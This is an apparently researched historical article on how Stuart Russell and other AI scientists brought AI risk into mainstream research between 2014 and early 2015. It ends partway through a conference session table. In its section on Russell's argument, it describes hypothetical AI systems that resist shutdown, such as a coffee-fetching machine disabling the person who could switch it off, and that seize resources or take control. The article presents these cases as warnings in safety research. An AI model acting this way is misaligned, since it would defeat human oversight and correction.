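# Mainstream AI scientists and the public warning about AI risk, 2014 to 2016

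## Before 2014: AI risk outside the mainstream of AI research

Between April 2014 and the end of 2016, a group of senior computer scientists began to argue publicly that very capable artificial intelligence (AI) could be dangerous, and that universities should study how to prevent the harm. The most prominent was Stuart Russell, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook. Russell published an opinion article with the physicist Stephen Hawking and two others in April 2014. A conference in Puerto Rico followed in January 2015, then an open letter with a research agenda. A research centre led by Russell opened at Berkeley in August 2016.

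Other people, some of them famous, had warned about AI risk before mainstream AI scientists did. Mainstream AI scientists here means researchers who had standing in the AI profession before the debate about risk began, such as professors at leading departments, heads of scientific societies and directors of industrial laboratories. The subject had little respect in universities before these scientists supported it, and that is the starting point for judging whether their support made it respectable there.

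### Objectives, value alignment and superintelligence

Engineers usually build an AI system to maximize a quantity called its objective, which researchers also call a reward or a utility function. The results of an action are rarely certain, so in the standard formulation the system picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility, E[U | a]. This is the average value of the objective U over everything that might follow from *a*, weighted by probability. One example is DQN, a program from the company DeepMind. *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Quanta Magazine's interview with Russell, describes how DQN received only the picture on the screen of an Atari video game and the goal of raising the score. Nobody had told it what an alien or a bullet was, but within hours it played better than people.

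Unlike a game, a household has no built-in score, so whoever writes the objective for a household robot has to include everything that matters. In the interview, Russell gave the example of a robot that finds the fridge empty and the children hungry, and cooks the cat. The robot did well by the measure its makers chose, but they had left out something so obvious that they never thought to write it down. Value alignment is the task of making the objective an AI system pursues match what people want. It is one part of AI safety research, which aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than to make them more capable.

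If a robot cooks a cat, its owner can switch it off. The worry is that nobody might be able to switch off a more capable system. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks, might be able to stop people from correcting a faulty objective. A programming mistake could then, in principle, become an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. No such system existed in 2014, and much of the disagreement among researchers was about whether one was possible and how soon.

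### Warnings without a research programme

Concern about AI risk is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, argued that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that we should at some stage expect them to take control. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) came closer to the modern argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He warned that if a machine acts too fast for us to interfere, the goal we build into it has to be what we actually want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

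Good found it curious that "this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction", a remark Russell later put on a lecture slide that the Future of Life Institute keeps online. The remark stayed true for a long time. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists scattered books and essays for the following decades, many by futurists and novelists, and no organisation devoted to the problem until 2000. Turing and Wiener had as much scientific prestige as anyone who spoke up in 2014, so prestige alone can't have been enough to bring the risk into mainstream research, and neither left a problem that a graduate student could work on.

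### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

The profession did officially look into the matter once. Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies. In 2008 he convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The 25 people listed as participants in AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* include Barbara Grosz, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell and Tom Dietterich, but not Russell.

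The members split into three subgroups, on long-term outcomes, shorter-term problems, and law and ethics. They talked by email and phone for several months, then met at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. The chairs chose the place partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA. But Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, noted that the biologists could already modify genes and met amid a moratorium on their own research, whereas AI scientists openly called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing.

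The panel reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and about a large-scale loss of control. Members still agreed that more research on verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a sharper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical work could establish how likely one was. But the long-term subgroup advised explaining to the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and turning attention back to nearer-term problems.

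Little came of the panel. The chairs called their August 2009 text an interim report and wrote that the final one had not yet appeared; when a book reprinted the text in 2012, it was still titled *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*. Dietterich thought the meeting interesting but short on concrete results, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014). Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, that the panel had felt no great urgency, and that the warnings had come from outside AI and struck members as alarmist. The lack of a sequel is not very surprising, since the panel had judged the danger improbable and recommended reassurance, which gave funding agencies no reason to pay for work on it.

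Horvitz continued his work in early 2014 by proposing to Stanford University a hundred-year study of AI's effects on society, which Stanford accepted that June. The framing memo, Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, covered eighteen topics, including loss of control and the slow arrival of useful AI in hospitals and elsewhere. Horvitz expected the harm from such delays to continue to outweigh the concerns that some people had voiced about AI.

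### Who worked on the problem, and why AI researchers did not

In early 2014, three small organisations did most of the work on AI risk. The oldest was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley with no tie to the university there. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer and researcher, founded it with two others in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which initially aimed to build a friendly, self-improving AI itself. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford was founded in 2005 and led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge started only in 2013. Its advisory board included Hawking and Russell (University of Cambridge, 2014).

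These groups also studied forecasting, ethics and dangers other than AI, so fewer people were trying to solve the technical problem than three institutes might suggest. According to MIRI's July 2015 post *An Astounding Year*, fewer than five people had been working full-time on AI alignment twelve months earlier. MIRI was counting its own kind of work, and a broader definition would have included people working on software verification or robot safety. Even a generous count would be tiny compared with the thousands of people in AI research.

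The best contemporary account of why other AI researchers kept away from the subject comes from Russell, who spoke in February 2014 to staff of GiveWell, a charity evaluator then looking into the social effects of AI research. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) paraphrases what he told them. For years, he explained, the idea of machines harming human society had belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the AI community, usually people without strong technical credentials. Researchers who had devoted their careers to the benefits of AI, he said, sometimes took talk of risk as an attack on the field by people who feared technology. Working on distant dangers also took time away from projects that would produce results soon.

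The field's history probably added to the reluctance. Twice, at the end of the 1960s and again after a boom in the 1980s, AI researchers had promised far more than they delivered, and an "AI winter" of lost interest followed the second collapse. Russell (2020) recalls in *Human Compatible* that his AI course at Berkeley had 25 students in 1990; by the time of the book it had over nine hundred. People who had lived through these collapses had reason to distrust any large claim about what machines would soon do, and predictions of catastrophe depend on such claims as much as predictions of utopia do.

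In the GiveWell conversation, however, the obstacle Russell emphasized most was the lack of a technical framework. Researchers who took the danger seriously had no agreed way to state the problem, so they could not tell a good result from a bad one. He suggested that about a dozen researchers go away together for a week or two to work out a framework, which they might publish with some first results a few years later.

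### Stuart Russell's route to the subject

Russell was part of the AI mainstream. He earned a physics degree at Oxford in 1982 and a computer science doctorate at Stanford in 1986, and has taught at Berkeley since. In 1995 he shared the Computers and Thought Award of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's main conferences. The same year he and Peter Norvig, later head of research at Google, published the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. According to the biographical note in Russell's *Human Compatible*, over 1,300 universities in 118 countries use it, which means that a large share of working AI researchers learned the subject from it.

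The textbook's final section, "What If We Do Succeed?", mentions good and bad outcomes but reaches no firm conclusion. Russell traces the question to David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a young scholar asks a panel of eminent literary theorists what would follow if everyone agreed with them. They have no answer. Russell thought the leaders of AI, whose stated aim was human-level or superhuman intelligence, would also be unable to say what would follow if they succeeded. He told GiveWell that a workshop he ran in the late 1990s, "The Big Picture", left him with the impression that most people in the field were not interested in discussing the long-term effects of major advances.

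By 2010, when the third edition came out, many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but in Russell's recollection they were mostly outsiders. By 2013 he had become convinced that the question belonged in the mainstream and was possibly the most important one facing humanity. He first presented the idea to the public that November, in a talk to mostly retired people at the Dulwich Picture Gallery in London. He asked them to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had sent word that it would arrive in thirty to fifty years. There would be pandemonium, he said, yet hardly anyone was preparing for superintelligent AI, which was much more likely to arrive.

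Russell wrote this memoir several years after the events, and memoirs make a life look more orderly than it was, but two documents support his account. The textbook section appeared in 1995, and the GiveWell notes predate the article with Hawking by about two months and already contain its main points. The notes also include a reason for the timing, which is missing from the story about the novel. Progress in many parts of AI had sped up and the commercial incentives had become immense, so the case for putting the question off was weaker than it had been five or ten years before.

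### Five signs of academic legitimacy

Academic legitimacy means acceptance of a subject as proper research. It is partly a matter of mood and hard to measure directly, but there are signs of it that anyone can check: whether universities create posts for the subject, funders give grants for it, the main conferences and journals take its papers, and students learn it, and what researchers say about it when asked.

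There were almost no research posts in early 2014. MIRI estimated that there were fewer than five full-time researchers, and none of the three organisations was part of a computer science department. A doctoral student in AI who wanted to work on value alignment would have had trouble finding a supervisor.

The early organisations got their money from private donors. Timelines Wiki names Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as key funders. Russell thought a grant from the National Science Foundation or from DARPA, the US military's research agency, was conceivable but unlikely until a technical framework existed. Dietterich told GiveWell that funding agencies tended to care less about safety than about making AI systems more capable. The US Air Force had begun a related programme on testing and verifying autonomous systems, but Russell expected it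 to stay focused on the next generation of military craft and weapons.

The main AI conferences had hosted a little more work related to safety before 2014 than the early safety groups suggested. According to MIRI, AAAI held its first workshop on safety and ethics in 2015, and IJCAI and NIPS (a leading machine learning conference, now NeurIPS) held their first sessions or workshops on AI safety the same year. But AAAI had hosted a symposium on machine ethics in 2005. Dietterich also pointed to work by Oren Etzioni and Dan Weld on the difficulty of giving machines anything like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and he said that the AI community regarded such research as legitimate. Researchers could therefore respectably study how to keep a program from doing damage, but value alignment for systems more capable than people had no regular place at these conferences.

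The standard AI textbook discussed AI risk, which was unusual for a fringe idea. By the third edition, the book had a section on ethics and risks, but it was only a few pages in a very long book, and a lecturer could easily skip it.

Few opinions are on record. Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, thought that risks from advanced AI were probably not a significant concern for the next 20 to 40 years, and that computer viruses and privacy mattered more, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014). He still thought the questions deserved at least a little thought. Dietterich saw no evidence that runaway self-improvement was likely, because learning systems ran out of memory. One that he had worked on in the 2000s filled its disks in about a week. Both men had sat on the AAAI panel, so their views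 are hardly independent of its findings, and a handful of interviews cannot replace a survey. Opinion may also have been changing already. Selman says that "a good fraction" of AI researchers changed their minds about five years after the panel, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear after half a century of trying.

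## 2014: the op-ed with Hawking and Russell's argument about objectives

In April 2014 American cinemas began showing *Transcendence*, a science-fiction film in which Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher whose mind lives on inside a computer. Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek used the film's release to publish a short article in the Huffington Post, *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* (2014). On 1 May the Independent, a British newspaper, ran almost the same text as *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'* (2014). The two articles brought a mass audience the warning that Russell had earlier tried out on a room of retired people in Dulwich.

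The article has seven short paragraphs and contains little that would persuade a sceptical AI researcher. Russell supplied the missing step in its argument in November, in a comment near the bottom of a discussion page on Edge.org.

### Four authors, one of them an AI researcher

Hawking was probably the most famous scientist alive. Wilczek, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had won a Nobel Prize in 2004 for work on the strong nuclear force, and Tegmark, also at MIT, was a cosmologist who had just written a popular book. Russell was the only one of the four with standing in AI, and the Independent's author note identified him by his Berkeley professorship and his textbook.

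The four already had ties. *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines*, a notice on the website of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), describes Tegmark, Russell and Hawking as advisers to the centre and Wilczek as a Nobel laureate who joined them. Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that year, and Scientific American later traced the public warnings of Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk to his initiative.

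Even so, much of the content looks like Russell's. Five months earlier, in Dulwich, he had used the article's comparison with a message from aliens. According to *Will AI Be Humanity's Last Act?*, an episode of the podcast The Edge (unconnected with Edge.org), the line about the biggest event in human history, and perhaps the last, also comes from a lecture he gave around that time. In his February conversation with GiveWell, he had already mentioned that the United Nations and Human Rights Watch supported a ban on autonomous weapons, which became the article's near-term example.

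Hawking, Russell and their co-authors complained that only four institutes did serious research on the problem. They had ties to two of the four, CSER and FLI, which gave them a stake in the claim, and the Independent's note on them mentions neither connection. Their complaint still seems about right, judging by how few full-time researchers MIRI could count.

The Independent's version differs from the April version only in details. "Worst mistake ever" became "worst mistake in history", and the aliens' text message became simply a message. The April version's closing paragraphs, which the blogger Eugene Wei copied out in *We should take Skynet seriously*, call the institutes "small" and add that the question is not only for scientists, industrialists and generals. Neither phrase appears in the Independent.

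### The argument of the article

The op-ed begins with recent advances, including self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the phone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. Its authors describe these as symptoms of an arms race in information technology, driven by record investment and a maturing theory, and expect them to look minor beside what the coming decades bring. They then turn to the benefits, arguing that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence, so nobody can predict what people might achieve with much more of it, though an end to war, disease and poverty would be high on the list.

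Hawking and his co-authors present the risks in the order they might arrive. Armed forces were already considering weapons that choose their own targets. Somewhat later, AI might bring both great wealth and great disruption to the economy, a point they take from *The Second Machine Age* by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. For the long term, they argue that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a human brain. They add I. J. Good's point that a machine of superhuman intelligence could keep improving its own design. They imagine such machines outsmarting financial markets, manipulating political leaders and developing weapons that people do not understand.

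The most useful sentence in the article connects the near and distant risks: in the short term the effect of AI depends on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". Who controls a weapon or a labour market is a political question, but whether anyone can control a machine more capable than its makers is at least partly a technical one, and computer science departments were not working on it.

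The op-ed ends with the alien message from Russell's Dulwich talk, and adds the joke that people would hardly reply with a promise to leave the lights on. The comparison works well as a complaint about inattention but is looser as an analogy, because aliens would bring their own aims and a known arrival time, whereas people build AI systems themselves and can see how far they have got. Preparing for AI is therefore easier than preparing for an invasion, which also makes the neglect harder to excuse.

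The op-ed gives almost no evidence for its argument, as one would expect at its length. The claim about physics is the safest part. Brains exist, so matter can think, and it would be odd if evolution had found the best possible arrangement. But physics permits many things that nobody knows how to build, and the claim doesn't show when, or whether, engineers will find the design. The op-ed also gives no reason to expect self-improvement to speed up rather than slow down, though each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Dietterich raised a similar doubt with GiveWell on 28 April, between the op-ed's two publications, when he described the learning system that had filled its disks.

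The larger omission is that the op-ed never explains why a very capable machine would act against people. A system that could outwit the financial markets might have no reason to harm anyone. A reader who had just seen the film could easily fill the gap with its plot.

They were otherwise careful. They gave no date more specific than "the coming decades", called the explosive transition only "possible", and attributed no hatred or ambition to machines. They did not ask anyone to slow AI research, and the article ends by inviting everyone to think about how to get the benefits and avoid the risks.

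### Hawking in the headlines

Most of the press treated the article as Hawking's. The Independent itself put his name first in the headline and mentioned "a group of leading scientists" in the line beneath. TechRadar's *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control* names all four authors but credits Hawking alone with listing the institutes. It also reports that computers more powerful than the brain are likely within the coming decades, a firmer forecast than the four had made.

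Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger* at least acknowledged that Hawking had coauthors. Uproxx's *Stephen Hawking Is Not The Biggest Fan Of Artificial Intelligence* quotes a Daily Mail passage that described Hawking as a "Nobel Prize-winning physicist". Hawking never won the prize; the laureate among the authors was Wilczek.

In December Hawking made a stronger claim, this time on his own. The BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* reports that the subject came up because machine learning experts at the company Swiftkey had helped to upgrade his communication system. He said that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, because it would redesign itself ever faster while biological evolution held people back. He was repeating the self-improvement argument, again without mentioning the system's objective. Critics also directed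 their replies at him. *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, a rebuttal by an AI researcher, opens with regret at having to contradict "a much-loved genius".

Hawking's fame brought the warning to outlets that would hardly have covered a Berkeley computer scientist. It also made the warning easier to dismiss, because critics could point out that a cosmologist was talking about somebody else's field. Russell's signature mattered most for academic legitimacy because he had co-written the standard AI textbook, but people who read only the headlines could not have known he had signed.

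### Russell's comment on Edge.org

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) responded to the warnings in *The Myth Of AI*, a talk that Edge.org published on 14 November. He objected to the story that computers will come alive, surpass people and take over, which he compared to a religion, but not to the algorithms themselves, some of which he had worked on. He argued that the story was harmful because it led to promises that nobody could keep, and so to AI winters, encouraged people to trust recommendation systems that nobody could check against a baseline, and hid the millions of human translators whose unpaid examples make automatic translation work.

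The site's editor, John Brockman, invited comments of up to 500 words, and eighteen people sent one. Russell's came late. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), which is dated 18 November and replies to several of the other comments, mentions Russell's only in an update.

In his comment "Of Myths and Moonshine", Russell conceded that many arguments about AI risk were unconvincing, especially those that relied on Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip) or on machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil. His own concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions".

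"Quality" here means expected utility, and the utility function U normally comes from the human designer. A machine's decisions can therefore improve by the field's own measure while getting worse for everyone around it. Russell saw two problems. First, U may not match human values, which are very hard to define precisely. Second, a sufficiently capable system will try to stay in existence and acquire resources whatever U is, because both help with its assigned task.

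Russell put the first point more sharply in a 2015 essay for Edge, writing that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". He wrote that AI had followed statistics, economics and operations research in treating the utility function as specified from outside. If the result is terrible, the engineer can reply that the decisions were excellent and only the utility function was wrong. We would not accept that excuse from a person, because we expect people to learn what is desirable as well as what is true.

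Training the machine by reward instead of writing down its objective does not avoid the difficulty, because somebody still has to define when the reward arrives, as Russell had told GiveWell in February. He has since extended the argument to language models, which learn by imitating human text. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he argued that a system trained to imitate people will probably acquire goals like theirs and pursue them for itself.

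Russell wrote in the comment that when a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. He compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which people get exactly what they ask for rather than what they want.

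### Ten units and three uses

In a small example, a machine divides ten units of a resource among three uses, *x*, *y* and *z*, so that *x* + *y* + *z* = 10 and none is negative. People need all three uses, so a split is worth the product *xyz* to them. But the machine's builder specified only *x* as its objective. In Russell's terms, *n* is 3 and *k* is 1.

People might choose (4, 3, 3) without the machine, which is worth 4 × 3 × 3 = 36, the most that whole units allow. The machine ranks the splits by *x* alone, so it picks (10, 0, 0), which is worth 0. Its ranking doesn't penalize *y* or *z*, but each unit given to them leaves one fewer for *x*.

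The table is calculated as if the remaining units go to *y* and *z* in the way that suits people best, so if anything it understates the damage.

| Units on *x* | Best use of the rest (*y*, *z*) | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 4, 4 | 32 |
| 3 | 4, 3 | 36 |
| 4 | 3, 3 | 36 |
| 5 | 3, 2 | 30 |
| 6 | 2, 2 | 24 |
| 7 | 2, 1 | 14 |
| 8 | 1, 1 | 8 |
| 9 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0, 0 | 0 |

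At first the machine's score and the value to people rise together. Someone who tested a weak version that could only get *x* from 1 to 3 would conclude that the objective was good. With a version that reaches 5, people lose 6 of their 36, and with one that reaches 9 they lose everything. All three versions have the same objective and differ only in their ability to pursue it. Russell was more cautious about the general case, writing in the 2015 essay for Edge that we do not yet understand how much the danger from small errors in value alignment grows as decision-making improves.

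The result depends on the shared budget. If each use had its own supply, *x* could reach 10 regardless of the others. The machine would still set *x* to 10, but it would gain nothing by changing *y* and *z*. If both were at 3 and it left them there, people would get 10 × 3 × 3 = 90, much more than before. But the machine would have no reason to protect *y* and *z* either, so they would stay at 3 only by luck.

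There are also intermediate cases. If the machine needs a unit of *y* for every unit of *x*, its best choice from a shared budget of ten is (5, 5, 0). It keeps some *y* because *y* is useful, but *z* is still 0, and so is the value to people. Russell wrote that optimizers "often" go to extremes, and the qualifier is necessary because in cases like this *y* does not go to an extreme.

Adding the missing variables to the objective is not always enough. If a machine maximizes the sum *x* + *y* + *z*, every possible split scores 10, so the objective doesn't favor (4, 3, 3) over (10, 0, 0). If *x* counts even slightly more than the others, the machine chooses (10, 0, 0) again. The designer also has to get the form of the objective right, which makes the problem harder than Russell's sentence about *k* and *n* suggests.

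How much this matters in practice depends on how many trade-offs a machine faces. A household robot with a battery and no bank account competes with its owners over very little. Russell's second point matters here because a system that can acquire its own money, energy or computers starts to compete with people for the same resources. MIRI's reply to the Edge discussion gives the extreme case of a superhuman machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi. It would best achieve that goal by converting everything available into computing hardware and removing anyone who might interfere.

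Self-preservation follows by similar reasoning. In a later exchange, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell described a machine that is rewarded only for fetching coffee and has a button that disables the one person who might switch it off. If that person would otherwise switch it off with probability *p*, and pressing the button carries no penalty, the machine raises its chance of fetching the coffee from 1 − *p* to 1 by pressing it. It therefore presses the button, even though the model includes no emotion or desire for power. The conclusion depends on the assumption that the machine values only fetching coffee, and Russell was warning against giving a machine an objective like that.

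### Objections in the Edge discussion

Several participants attacked a different argument from this one. The physicist Lee Smolin was puzzled that people worried about AI seemed to offer only a prediction from Moore's law. Russell had already given up that argument. MIRI disowned it too, and pointed out that its own forecasts were later than those of the world's most cited AI scientists, whose median estimate in a recent survey was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050.

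The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that the fear of AI projects "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, and that the goal has to come from somewhere else. Conquerors and killers, in his view, are products of natural selection in one species of primate. All of this seems right, and it helps Russell's case more than it hurts it. If intelligence does not give a machine good or bad goals, its goals depend on what its designers specified, and they may have specified them badly.

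A machine's knowledge of what people want helps them only if its objective refers to what they want. A natural objection is that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to know what we had meant. It might well know, but the machine in the example would still choose (10, 0, 0) even if it understood perfectly that people value *xyz*, because it chooses by *x*. The two men did not settle the matter in 2014, and they debated it again on a Future of Life Institute podcast after Russell's *Human Compatible* came out.

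Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, could not see what an AI would gain by making itself unalterable. MIRI answered that a system is more likely to achieve its present goal if it keeps that goal, as the coffee machine illustrates. Kelly also remarked that AIs had not yet made a decision their creators regretted. MIRI pointed to the trading programs that nearly bankrupted the firm Knight Capital faster than any person could react. That is a fair reply, though the failure was closer to an ordinary software fault than to a capable system pursuing the wrong objective.

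Lanier's argument against the fear of a takeover does address part of Russell's. He imagined cheap, printable drones that kill people, and argued that the harm would come from the drone, which he called the actuator, whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI program sent it out. Society would have to find a way to control drones in any case. MIRI compared this to crediting human dominance of the planet to our bodies rather than our intelligence. Russell gave a more practical answer in his comment, which was that a machine with an internet connection can already reach billions of screens and most of our infrastructure, so the actuators are in place. Lanier is still right that limits on what a machine can reach are worth having. In the example, a machine that cannot move units out of *y* and *z* does no damage with the wrong objective. Lanier also thought no existing algorithm was good enough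 to run the drones, and Russell would hardly have disagreed about the algorithms of 2014.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the danger was centuries away. Russell answered with a story from nuclear physics, which gave his comment its title. The story shows that the idea that makes something possible can come within hours of an expert calling it impossible. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, a world authority on the atom, dismissed the hope of getting power from the transmutation of atoms as "the merest moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction while crossing a road by Russell Square in London.

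The story shows that an expert's confidence that something is far off is weak evidence that it is, but readers can easily take too much from it. Szilard had only an idea hours after Rutherford's statement, and he did not demonstrate a fission reaction in uranium until March 1939, five and a half years later. People also remember Rutherford's remark because it turned out to be wrong, while the AI researchers who promised too much in the 1960s and 1980s erred in the other direction.

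Russell wrote that his argument did not prove AI would be the end of the world, and that it did not need to. It only had to be a convincing argument for a "more-than-infinitesimal possibility". That standard seems about right for paying some computer scientists to study a problem, though it would be very low for banning a technology.

Unlike the sceptics in the discussion, Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, agreed with Bostrom that the work was essential. She wrote that the AAAI had formally addressed the ethics of AI in a series of panels over the previous five years, a more favourable account of the profession than Russell usually gave. But her examples were the care of frail old people and the choice of whom to kill on a battlefield, which are questions about what people should let machines do. Whether a machine's objective matches what its designers want is a separate question, and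 the AAAI's 2009 panel had done little to encourage study of it.

### A different goal for AI research

Russell ultimately wanted the field to change its aim. He wrote that researchers should stop pursuing pure intelligence and build intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* notes that he rejected regulation of basic research as misdirected, given the possible benefits, and that he compared value alignment to containment in nuclear fusion, which fusion researchers regard as part of their own job. Colleagues who took talk of risk for an attack on AI could accept this more easily than the alien message, because Russell was asking them to do AI properly, including the work on alignment they had been leaving to others.

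"Provably" was a strong claim, and Russell admitted to Quanta Magazine the following spring that the phrase was deliberately provocative, since proof and human values seem not to belong together. He hoped to show that a machine that had got the basics right could not do much harm, even if some values remained mysterious or disputed. Some proofs looked easy, such as showing that the Atari program DQN, as written, could never change its goal of raising the score. The proof is harder for a machine that can act in the physical world and might tamper with whatever produces its score. It is harder still for a program that rewrites itself, because Turing had shown that no general method can decide even whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

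Russell suggested that a machine could get the right objective through inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring someone's objective from their behaviour. In his example for Edge, a robot that watches its owner make coffee each morning learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. It is supposed to use this knowledge to help its owner, without coming to want coffee for itself. People are inconsistent and weak-willed, so their behaviour is an unreliable guide to what they value. Russell therefore proposed a machine that starts out very unsure about what people want and avoids risks, so it would ask many questions before doing anything serious. He did not yet have the mathematics for this, which came in 2016 at his new centre.

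He was also optimistic that commercial incentives would push companies to get values right. A robot that puts the cat in the oven will not sell, and he told Quanta Magazine that one or two such accidents would be enough to make people lose confidence. This is plausible for mistakes that show up early in cheap products, but less reassuring for an objective like the one in the table, which looks fine as long as the machine is weak.

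Russell's comment continued to circulate after the original discussion. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, shortened it to the two numbered problems and the sentence about *k* and *n* on its page *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*. Later surveys of AI researchers included a question about the argument.

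## January 2015: the Puerto Rico conference

By the end of 2014, Russell had presented his argument to newspaper readers and Edge.org contributors. From 2 to 5 January 2015, FLI held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", where his audience included many of the researchers who would have to act on that argument. Professors and AI company engineers attended alongside people from MIRI, FHI and CSER, whose work few AI researchers had taken seriously.

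The meeting was much larger and much shorter than the retreat Russell had proposed to GiveWell, so nobody could expect a technical framework from it. Its stated goal was to identify promising research directions. Judging by the arrangements, the organisers also wanted to let sceptical guests discuss the subject without embarrassment.

### Money, organisers and rules

The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), which contains the programme, thanks Jaan Tallinn, FLI and CSER for money and organisational help. Tallinn had co-founded both FLI and CSER, so the support came from a very small group. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), who was CSER's executive director, credits the funding to FLI and Tallinn alone in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

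Nine of the eleven members of the scientific organising committee worked in AI: Russell and his co-author Norvig; Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the AAAI panel; Francesca Rossi, the president of IJCAI; Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London; and DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. The other two were Tegmark and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Nobody on the committee worked for MIRI or FHI, so a researcher who distrusted those groups would have seen colleagues' names on the programme instead.

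In his talk at the conference, Tallinn said that arguments about AI risk needed "reputational support" to reach people who judge an argument by its source. He joked that CSER's main contribution had been to answer the question "existential risks? says who?" Tallinn had approached Hassabis at a conference in early 2011, then invested in DeepMind and joined its board. He called the company instrumental in organising the San Juan meeting. The committee was therefore less independent of its funder than a list of affiliations would suggest, although Google had bought DeepMind in January 2014.

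FLI admitted no journalists and invoked the Chatham House Rule, which usually lets people repeat what they heard without revealing who said it. FLI's version was stricter, since nobody could share a talk or statement without the speaker's permission. After the headlines about Hawking, AI professors had good reason not to speculate about superintelligence in front of reporters. Because of this privacy, there is no public record of the discussions.

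### Who came

Accounts of the meeting put attendance at about 70 or about 80. Conn's *2015* (2015), the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s review of its year, says about 80. The caption to the group photograph names 79 people, and 72 of them also appear in the participant list, *The Future of AI* (FLI, 2015), which has 77 short biographies. Horvitz and Norvig are in neither, so two of the committee's best-known members apparently did not attend.

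By main affiliation, 32 of the 77 people on the list were from universities, 23 from companies, 19 from the risk institutes (counting FLI) and three from elsewhere. The grouping is approximate, because Tegmark, Bostrom and CSER's co-founder Huw Price also held university chairs. Eleven of the company people worked for Google or DeepMind. Nobody on the list worked for Facebook, Microsoft or Baidu, which were also hiring AI researchers at the time.

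Only about a dozen of the university people were established professors in AI or a neighbouring field. Four of those had helped to organise the conference, which left perhaps seven whom it could have won over. But the group was influential. Dietterich was by then president of AAAI, one of the main scientific societies in AI, and Rossi headed one of the field's main conferences. Tom Mitchell was a past president of AAAI, and he and Dietterich had both sat on its 2009 panel.

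Some guests who later became influential were still students. Paul Christiano was working on a doctorate in theoretical computer science at Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt was studying machine learning at Stanford, Owain Evans was in the linguistics and philosophy department at MIT, and Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI, was a statistician at Harvard. Christiano went on to lead early work on training AI systems from human feedback, and Steinhardt became a professor at Berkeley. Evans and Krakovna also made careers in AI safety research. Another guest, Howie Lempel, was investigating global catastrophic risks for the Open Philanthropy Project, which later became the main initial funder of Russell's centre.

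### The order of the sessions

The conference had five three-hour sessions. After the overview on Saturday morning, a typical session had a few twenty-minute talks and a panel discussion. On both full days, the organisers left more than two hours after lunch for what the programme called "free play/breakout sessions on the beach".

| Session | Theme | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
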